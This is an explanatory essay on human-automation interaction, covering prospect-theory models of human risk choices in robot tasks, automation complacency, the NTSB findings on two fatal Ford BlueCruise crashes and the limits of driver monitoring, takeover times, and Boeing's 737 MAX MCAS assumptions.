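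Most people chose to stop in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95 per cent, but the worse one when it was 5 per cent. In control questions where one action was much better than the other, people chose the better action 93 per cent of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain the result. In the fitted risk-aware model, the caution comes from drivers overestimating both the chance of a red light and the loss from running it.

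Kwon and colleagues compared the models using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones. They reported its logarithm, and a lower number means a closer match. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3. The whole advantage came from the questions with a 5 per cent chance of red, as the two models did equally well at 95 per cent, where most people chose correctly.

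However, Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same answers they had used to fit them. The risk-aware model has more parameters, and it can give the worse action a probability above 50 per cent, which the noisily rational model cannot. The risk-aware model was therefore almost bound to fit better wherever most people chose the worse action. The researchers acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

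The survey is also weak evidence about collisions. Participants risked neither a ticket nor a crash, and eight seconds is longer than a driver usually has at a yellow light. The timed questions always came first, so practice could have hidden some of the effect of hurry. The bias it measured was towards stopping. Kwon and colleagues did show that their model can fit drivers who rush a light that is about to turn red, but those drivers were simulated, not survey participants.

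### Stacking cups with a robot

In the second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower took more effort, never fell and earned 20 points. A quicker design earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time. The quicker tower's expected score is $0.2 \times 105 = 21$ points, so it is the better choice by one point.

Kwon and colleagues first asked 50 people online which tower they would build. The participants knew the points for each tower and watched five videos of each. The stable tower stood every time and the risky one stood once. A large majority chose the stable tower. The log divergence was −8.7 for the risk-aware model and −1.3 for the noisily rational one, a difference the researchers report as highly significant. But the statistical test's 29 degrees of freedom match the 30 sets of parameters the researchers drew when fitting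 each model, not the 50 participants. The test therefore seems to measure how consistently the fitting worked, and provides little evidence about whether other people would choose the same way.

Ten people from Stanford then did the task with a real robot. Each practised ten times, then built one tower with the robot using the noisily rational model and one with it using the risk-aware model. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the risky one, so it often reached for a cup that its partner wanted and had to stop and plan a new movement. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt more efficient, though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

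This is the study's best evidence that a wrong model of people causes trouble in a physical task, because the robots acted on their predictions, which affected whether they got in the way. The evidence for safety is less direct. Kwon and colleagues used the length of the arm's path as their indicator of safety, reasoning that a robot that interferes has to take a longer route. But a robot can take a long detour without harming anyone, or injure a hand with a short, fast movement. The study also had only ten participants, six of whom had worked with the robot before.

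Kwon and colleagues fitted their parameters to people's choices of tower. A designer without such data might take the parameters from 1992, which give

$$V(\text{risky}) = 0.261 \times 105^{0.88} \approx 15.7, \qquad V(\text{stable}) = 20^{0.88} \approx 14.0.$$

The theory then predicts that people will choose the risky tower, and a robot that used it would reach for the wrong cup, as the noisily rational robot did. If people instead take the 20 per cent at face value, the risky tower is worth only $0.2 \times 105^{0.88} \approx 12.0$, and the prediction is right. So a designer can know that people misweigh small probabilities, apply the standard correction and still get the wrong answer. To predict what people will do, the designer also needs to know the direction and strength of the bias in that particular task.

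Prospect theory may well be unnecessary to explain the tower choice. The risky tower has only a slightly higher expected value, so a very slight dislike of risk is enough to make the stable one preferable. With undistorted odds, expected utility favours the stable tower for any utility exponent below 0.97. A noisily rational model with a slightly curved utility function would therefore fit most people's choices without assuming any bias. Wanting to see the tower stand would also explain the preference.

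### Risks described and risks experienced

The 1992 parameters do much better in a maze game that Kwon and colleagues report in their appendix. Seventeen players chose routes through a grid with a 95 per cent chance of one set of rewards and a 5 per cent chance of another. Twelve of them passed up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. With the median parameters, the gamble is worth about 2.2 and the sure points about 1.8, so the theory predicts their choice. The maze was also a fairer test of the risk-aware model, because Kwon and colleagues fitted it to each player's route in one game and scored it on another. It still predicted better overall. The maze required a series of moves, whereas the towers had involved one choice at a time.

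The maze players were given the odds in the rules, whereas the tower builders had to learn them from videos or practice. Psychologists have found that this difference often affects people's choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions from description, such as those based on a weather forecast or a drug leaflet, from decisions from experience, such as crossing a busy street. People tend to overweight rare events when they read about them and to underweight them when they learn from experience. This is known as the description-experience gap.

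Suppose people must choose between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same. At first they tend to accept the sure loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they prefer the gamble. This makes sense because someone who gambles five times has a 77 per cent chance of losing nothing.

The same process could explain the driver's behaviour in Kwon and colleagues' opening story. If a yellow light has a 5 per cent chance of turning red before he gets through, he has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten such lights without a red. If he does, he may come to treat the risk as close to zero. The survey could not detect this because it only described the risk to people, through percentages and summaries of other drivers' results. Its participants may have been more cautious than they would be on their way to work.

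Researchers disagree about what causes the description-experience gap. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attributed it to sampling error: people who see only a few cases usually see too few rare events, so they may be weighing what they saw sensibly. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the cause. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report two reanalyses and three new experiments in which the gap consistently ran the other way once they controlled for biases in what people had sampled. There is less disagreement that the two kinds of decision differ, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe the differences as systematic.

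The tower task does not establish why people avoided the risky tower. Someone who tries it five times during practice has a 33 per cent chance of never seeing it stand, so bad luck could have put off some of the people in the laboratory. But the people online saw it stand in exactly one video out of five, which is its true success rate, and they avoided it too. They may have given the one success too little weight, or they may have disliked risk slightly, which is enough to explain the choice.

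The cause matters to designers mainly when they choose a remedy. If people underestimate a risk because they have seen too few cases, telling them the true rate should help. If they give little weight to rare events even after seeing a fair sample, a stated rate may influence them less as time passes without an accident. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe descriptions and experience as powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk. A driver who has read the manual and then used the car for a year may have learned different things from each about how often the car fails.

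### Pushing against a robot arm

Most of these experiments involve no physical contact with a machine. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, University of Melbourne, 2025) reports a pilot study in which ten people held the handle of a robot that could push them. Each person had half a second to move the handle to a target 25 centimetres ahead. The robot either helped by moving straight towards the target or disturbed the movement by pushing left. A screen showed the probability of a disturbance, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Before each trial, the person could relax or start pushing right as a precaution, and the robot's push was strong enough to make this tiring.

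Five people pushed to the right almost regardless of the probability, while the other five adjusted to it. When the chance of a disturbance was 10 per cent, those who adjusted typically took the precaution in fewer than 10 per cent of trials. When it was 90 per cent, more than half of them took it in over 90 per cent of trials. Lin and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the low probability and overestimated the high one, and they call this broadly consistent with cumulative prospect theory. But it is the reverse of the 1992 pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

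The result may not involve any misperception of probability. A rational person doesn't match the rate of precautions to the rate of disturbances. Let success be worth 1 and failure −1, as Lin and colleagues assume, let the effort of pushing cost $C$, and let a precaution always work. If the chance of a disturbance is $p$, pushing is worth $1 - C$ and relaxing is worth $1 - 2p$, so a rational person pushes whenever $2p > C$ and otherwise never does. Adding random error gives

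$$P(\text{push}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta(2p - C)\big)}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, people push in 4 per cent of trials when the chance of a disturbance is 10 per cent, and in 96 per cent when it is 90 per cent. They appear to underreact to the low chance and overreact to the high one, although they have judged every probability correctly.

Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no outcomes, and found that it described the choices about as well as prospect theory did. Because that curve has the same mathematical form as the equation above, the pilot gives no clear reason to prefer prospect theory to a noisily rational model that includes the cost of effort. Lin and colleagues are cautious about their prospect theory fit, since different starting values led to quite different estimates of the probability weights. Every participant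 went through the probabilities in rising or falling order, and some said they had relied on what happened in earlier trials, so the results mix responses to the stated probabilities with learning from experience.

The split between the two groups is a more useful finding for robot design, though a sample of ten people is too small to show how common each strategy is. Suppose that when a disturbance is unlikely, half of all users still brace every time and the other half brace 4 per cent of the time. The average is 52 per cent, which describes neither group. A robot that plans for the average will often misjudge how hard its partner is already pushing when it starts to move. Telling users the odds may do little to change how some of them behave. One said, "I trust myself more than the robot".

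## Why people stop watching a machine that usually works

Some people who held the Melbourne robot's handle braced against it whatever the odds, so they relied on the machine too little. Drivers of partly automated cars tend to rely on the automation too much. It steers and controls speed, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to act. The better the automation works, the less there seems to be to watch for.

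In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to monitor the automation, although people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. The person also loses practice at the job, and needs that practice most when the automation fails.

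### Overreliance, complacency, automation bias and vigilance

Overreliance means relying on a machine more than its reliability in the situation warrants. Complacency means watching too little. Automation bias means following a wrong cue from the machine, or missing an event because the machine did not flag it. Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals, and it declines over a long watch even when there is no machine to rely on, as with a lookout on a ship.

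Suppose a hands-free car is approaching a stopped truck that its software has not detected. A driver who is reading messages is complacent. A driver who sees the truck but waits because no warning has sounded shows automation bias. A driver who is slow to notice the truck after watching an empty road for an hour has lost vigilance, which can happen even if he never trusted the car. Rest would help this third driver, but not the one reading messages.

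Accident investigators use these terms more loosely. A footnote in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives misuse and automation bias as other names for overreliance, depending on the situation. So when the board blames overreliance for a crash, it may not have established which of these mental errors the driver made.

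In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had participants do a simulated flight task, either alone or with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. A designer who relies on a person to catch the machine's errors needs that person to keep checking independently, and the aid seems to have weakened that checking.

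Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, a warning in the owner's manual will not help much.

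Watching a reliable machine less closely can be sensible, because attention is limited and other tasks need it. A driver who checked his car's automated steering as often as he would check a learner's would be wasting effort. He is complacent only if he checks it less than its reliability justifies, and he rarely knows how reliable it is.

### Learning from trips without a failure

If a machine fails on one trip in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 trips is

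$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

About 82 per cent of users will therefore have a perfect record. Like the factory workers' clean checks, this is weak evidence of safety. With a machine that fails on one trip in 100,000, 99.8 per cent of users would have the same record, so it should raise a driver's odds that he has the safer machine by a factor of only about 1.2. But after most of a year's commuting, the evidence probably feels stronger than that, and the description-experience gap would lower his estimate of the risk further.

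The consequences of inattention take even longer to appear than the machine's faults. Suppose our driver has become so inattentive that he would miss half of all failures. He would then miss a failure on one trip in 2,000, and would have a 90 per cent chance of completing another 200 trips without missing one. Near misses could teach him to be more careful, but only if he is watching when they happen.

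The NTSB describes the same process on the road. A driver first forms beliefs about the car from the manual or a demonstration at the dealership, then revises them as he uses it. He may learn that the car can handle a straight road in light traffic, and stop paying attention there.

### What a human backup is worth

Let $F$ be a failure of the machine and $M$ the person missing it. The chance that both happen is

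$$P(F \text{ and } M) = P(F) \times P(M \mid F),$$

where $P(M \mid F)$ is how often the person misses a failure when there is one. If the machine fails once in 1,000 times and the person misses one failure in 100, both fail once in 100,000 times. If the person misses half the failures, both fail once in 2,000 times, which is 50 times as often. Lapses that happen to cluster on difficult roads have a similar effect, but here the machine's own good record causes the lapses.

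A more reliable machine can improve safety much less than its designers expect. Suppose an early version fails once in 10 times, which keeps its user alert enough to miss only one failure in 100. The machine and user then both fail once in 1,000 times. An improved version fails once in 1,000 times, but its user has relaxed and misses half the failures, so both fail once in 2,000 times. Making the machine 100 times as reliable has made the person and machine together only twice as reliable. These numbers are invented, and attention may not fall this far, but the calculation shows why designers can't assume that a miss rate measured with one version will hold for the next.

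It is hard to measure how well people monitor a reliable machine, because a test with many failures keeps them alert. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) put hazards in half the clips, and participants could detect them with 80 per cent accuracy from less than half a second of footage. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1 per cent of the clips, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. The participants were not driving or relying on a machine, so rarity alone seems to cause many misses. An engineer who tests a human backup with a failure every few minutes will probably overestimate how well it works.

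### Where drivers look when the car is steering

Studies on real roads mostly agree that drivers pay less attention to driving when partial automation is on. According to the NTSB, Reagan and colleagues found in 2021 and 2025 that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers also looked away from the road for longer at a time.

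Reagan and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether better automation makes people less attentive. They compared earlier and later systems from the same carmaker and found that drivers did considerably more unrelated things while using the later ones, which could steer for longer without a break. This fits the calculation above, but comparing two products cannot show how one driver's attention changes over months of use.

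Owners' beliefs about the car vary with the make. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, the share of owners who felt comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across three manufacturers (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024). Those who felt more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. Owners of all three makes thought it safer to do such things with the automation on than when driving manually. The survey can't separate the effect of the car from the effects of who buys it and what the advertising led them to expect. The Associated Press reported that at the NTSB's hearing on the Ford crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with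 her eyes closed.

Simulator studies suggest the same thing about a different kind of automation. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself and at times asked them to take over. Participants looked mostly at the road when they were driving, but spent long periods looking at a tablet when the car was driving, even though they had no other task. The tablet showed upcoming roadworks and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings, so they may have been using it to monitor the car. Cai and colleagues also cite Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), whose drivers directed 41 per cent of their gaze to the road under automation and 75 per cent when driving manually. Those drivers were busy with other activities, which may be allowed in a car that drives itself until it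 asks for help, but not under partial automation.

Drivers who watch less may crash more. In a 2024 IIHS study, Jessica Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, and she concluded that the feature is mainly a convenience. The study counted cars that had partial automation whether or not it was switched on, so it would understate any effect of using it, good or bad. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and drivers may behave differently in newer ones that let them take their hands off the wheel.

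### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

The hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, works only on certain mapped highways. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) puts these at 97 per cent of US and Canadian highways without intersections or traffic signals. Two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using this mode hit stopped vehicles eight days apart in 2024, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

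At 9.48 pm on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 75 miles an hour, five above the limit. A Honda had stopped in his lane, and another driver had just swerved around it. The road was lit and straight, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. He hit it from behind, and its driver died. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". He had been following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station.

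At 3.16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 miles an hour through a 45-mile-an-hour work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who had been standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

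The cars failed to brake, as Ford would have expected. Above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily is dangerous in fast traffic. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, requires a high level of confidence from the radar and camera combined. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

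A machine that usually works can still fail almost every time in one kind of situation. When a car is stopped in the lane ahead on a fast road at night, the driver is almost the only protection. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He could have followed moving traffic for all of those miles without learning how the car would respond to a stationary vehicle.

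The NTSB named overreliance among the causes of both crashes. Footage from the car's driver-facing camera in San Antonio gives this some support. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, with no glance at the road longer than 0.4 seconds. The car had twice warned him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. There was also evidence that he understood the system, which the board took as a sign that he had become complacent rather than confused about what it could do.

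But drivers also look at navigation screens when they are steering for themselves, and nobody can tell whether this driver would have looked up sooner in an ordinary car. Much of the support for inferring overreliance comes from the road studies. It is also unclear why the Honda's driver had stopped, though he may have done so because his blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. A driver who avoided the Honda didn't recall seeing any lights on it, although the NTSB found that some were probably lit. Police saw no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, but the NTSB could not get the records of his second phone, and he declined through his lawyer to be interviewed.

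The Philadelphia crash is much weaker evidence about automation, because any of several other factors could have caused a crash in a car without it. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a Pennsylvania standard of 0.08, and a test also found cannabis. An image from the driver-facing camera showed her holding what looked like a phone. She was driving 27 miles an hour over the limit. At that speed, the curve in the road left the Elantra in view for about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 at the limit, and a car that swerved out of her lane shortly before may have hidden it for part of that time. The board said these factors may have interacted. The automation may still have contributed by holding the speed and the lane for a driver who was unfit to do so herself. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors charged her with homicide while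 driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026.

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson called alcohol impairment a key factor. Ford had maintained throughout that BlueCruise is not a crash-avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

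The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia. In San Antonio, though, the drunk driver was in the car that the Ford hit, so alcohol may explain why that car was in the way but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it. Ford's statement about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the cars seem to have worked as designed and the design depended on a driver who was watching.

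### What driver monitoring measures and misses

Older systems estimated a driver's attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, the car registered such force for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Steering wheel force also does not show where the driver is looking. Ford's camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, which the NTSB regards as an improvement.

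Ford's monitor gave a first alert when the driver had looked away from the road continuously for five seconds. If the driver did not look back, it gave stronger alerts and eventually slowed the car. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could in principle look away 96 per cent of the time and never get an alert. The monitor rated the San Antonio driver as attentive during his last five seconds, although he was looking at the screen for four of them.

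None of his last three looks at the screen lasted more than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices. The problem was that he saw so little between them. Horrey and Wickens (2007) found in a simulator that drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and crashed more often. After looks shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The drivers in the study were steering the car themselves, and the hazard appeared only after they had looked up.

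Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The monitor must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. That total includes some time before those 30 seconds, because the look that triggered the alert 29 seconds before the crash must have started at least five seconds earlier. It also omits any shorter looks away between the alerts. The European rule might well have produced another warning, unless he looked at the road for two seconds after the last one.

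In Philadelphia, the monitor had the opposite problem. It recorded the driver's eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators tried to reproduce this in a parked Mach-E, with a volunteer holding a phone above the steering wheel. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, so it cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. Every time the volunteer looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the monitor classified him as looking at the windscreen. The test involved only one man in one car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash, but it shows that the monitor can make this mistake.

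Even a perfect eye tracker would measure only where a driver is looking. It would not detect a drunk driver's slow reactions, and Ford did not design its monitor to detect impairment or drowsiness. An eye tracker also would not detect automation bias, because a driver who is relying on the car can keep his eyes on the road until impact. The NTSB cites a study by Victor and colleagues (2018), which found that drivers sometimes notice a hazard and still expect the car to deal with it.

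There is little evidence on whether monitoring makes people more attentive. Both Ford drivers looked up when they were alerted, but the San Antonio driver was looking at the screen again within a few seconds of his second alert. The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB thinks she was probably holding her phone in a way that avoided further alerts. If so, the monitor changed where she held the phone without making her pay attention to the road.

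Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied everyday driving with partial automation that required hands on the wheel, and found that drivers got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 60 miles an hour, that is about one every three minutes. Drivers evidently did not learn from the warnings to keep their hands on the wheel, but they might have taken their hands off for longer without them. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar drivers with and without the warnings.

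Imperfect monitoring is still worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, if alerts cut the share of failures that a person misses from one half to one tenth, the machine and the person would both fail once in 10,000 times instead of once in 2,000. That is one fifth as many accidents, but still ten times as many as a designer would expect if they assumed that people miss one failure in 100.

### The NTSB's recommendations

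The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitors add up short looks away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation. These requests match what the monitors missed in the two crashes. The European Union already requires distraction warnings, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026.

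The board also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Neither driver had switched off emergency braking, so the first change would not have affected these crashes. The speed limiter could have made a difference in Philadelphia, where it was apparently off. But Ford let drivers set it up to 20 miles an hour above the limit, and at that setting the car could still have gone through the work zone at 65.

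In two further recommendations to NHTSA, the NTSB asks for cars to notify their makers of crashes and to record what the automation was doing, having concluded that the official crash count is probably too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to Tesla's cars reporting crashes automatically. Without records of crashes and of what the automation was doing, nobody can calculate how often the automation and the driver fail together.

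Better emergency braking would protect people without requiring anyone to pay attention. Under a rule that takes effect for most new US cars in September 2029, the brakes must prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour. Up to about 90, they must at least activate, but the rule does not specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 miles an hour began braking at the point where a car at 62 would have to brake to avoid a collision, it would hit the obstacle at about 39. By one estimate from US crash data, that reduction in impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

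In its last new recommendation, the board asks the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including designs that keep drivers involved, which it considers a stronger approach than warning them. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) studied cars in which the driver can easily steer along with the automation. These cars keep to the centre of the lane less exactly, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel this. The method cannot help in a hands-free car, because drivers must have their hands on the wheel. Manufacturers would also have to sell steering that feels less capable, whereas the systems that Reagan and colleagues compared had developed in the other direction.

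## Taking over when the machine fails

Even a driver who is watching the road may not be able to take over in time. In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person, either because the machine signals for it or because the person decides to intervene. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response, carry it out and bring the vehicle back to a steady state.

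A car moving at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30.6 metres every second, so it travels about 122 metres if the driver takes 4 seconds to respond, and about 244 metres if she takes 8. Braking firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, takes another 78 metres. She therefore needs about 200 metres to stop with a 4-second response, and 322 with an 8-second one.

### What slows each step

Suppose a car that is steering itself follows old lane markings towards a row of roadworks barriers. The driver is reading a message and notices late. When she looks up, she has to check whether there is a car beside her before she can decide whether to steer or brake. The same lapse of attention has delayed both her noticing the barriers and her decision. Because a driver who is slow at one step tends to be slow at the others, very slow takeovers will be more common than they would be if the delays were independent.

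Several alarms at once mainly make it harder to understand the problem and choose what to do. In an aircraft whose systems share data, one faulty sensor can set off a separate alert in each system that uses it, so the pilots see several problems when there is only one. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) cites research suggesting that competing alerts can exceed people's mental resources and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong thing first. Emergencies also require skills that pilots get little chance to practise.

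People can also be unsure who is in control. In many cars, pressing the brake switches off the automatic speed control, but pressing the accelerator may switch it off or override it temporarily, as Wang and Zhou (2026) explain in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. A driver used to one arrangement may lift her foot off the accelerator in another car and wrongly expect it to slow down, or to keep going.

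### How long people take

Human takeover time varies with the driver and the situation. Wang and Zhou cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, which measured how takeover time varies with the time available, the driver's other tasks, the type of warning and the urgency. They also cite Eriksson and Stanton (2017), who found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels between 58 and 785 metres in that time. Those drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times are a poor guide to emergencies. Most of the drivers were much faster than the slowest few, but a design has to allow for those few as well.

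To see why the average is a bad basis for a design, suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6. The share of drivers who need longer than $t$ seconds is then

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/3)}{0.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average is 3.6 seconds, so a designer might think that a 4-second warning is enough. But 32 per cent of drivers would respond too late. With 8 seconds, the figure falls to 5 per cent, and getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 12 seconds, or 370 metres. These numbers are invented, but any distribution with a long tail has the same problem.

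Recordings from real roads show what happens around a takeover, but they can't be used to measure reaction times because drivers often step in without a warning. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from partial automation. They reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 in which the driver was not simply about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. With often no warning to time from, they timed events from the moment the automation switched off. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to brake or steer before that moment, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

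The danger often increased after the driver had control. In 2,031 cases the gap to the vehicle ahead was still closing when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

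This does not mean that the drivers braked badly. If the gap is $s$, the closing speed $c$ and the braking relative to the car ahead $b$, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right) = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}.$$

A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second will hit it in 4 seconds if neither changes speed. If its driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, this time to collision keeps falling for just over a second before it starts to rise, even though she is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. A designer who counts the takeover as complete when the driver first touches the brake therefore leaves out part of the dangerous period.

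The recordings are also a selected sample. Every clip contains a takeover, so researchers can't use the clips to calculate how often drivers miss a failure altogether. Many clips came from volunteers who record their drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. These volunteers may know more than most drivers about what their cars can do.

A fast response can still be dangerous. A driver who swerves sharply within a second may hit a car in the next lane, and one who brakes as hard as possible may be hit from behind. In 17 per cent of takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on another vehicle, the driver braked at more than 5 metres per second squared. Some of those drivers probably had no alternative, but reaction times alone would not distinguish them from drivers who responded equally quickly and slowed down smoothly.

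### The Boeing 737 MAX

In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing took most of the steps in a takeover for granted. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down during manual flight. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

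Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow memorised procedures and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column. The NTSB report does not specify how many seconds "immediate" means. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, said in its guidance only that such forces would not last for any significant time. On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are.

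Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier controls and found the nose dropping. But it did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots had none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement, whatever caused it.

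The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, faced many warnings and faults. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during take-off, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this, but it happened again, and later more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

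A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They too countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it for the rest of the flight. They landed safely, but without the immediate response that Boeing had assumed.

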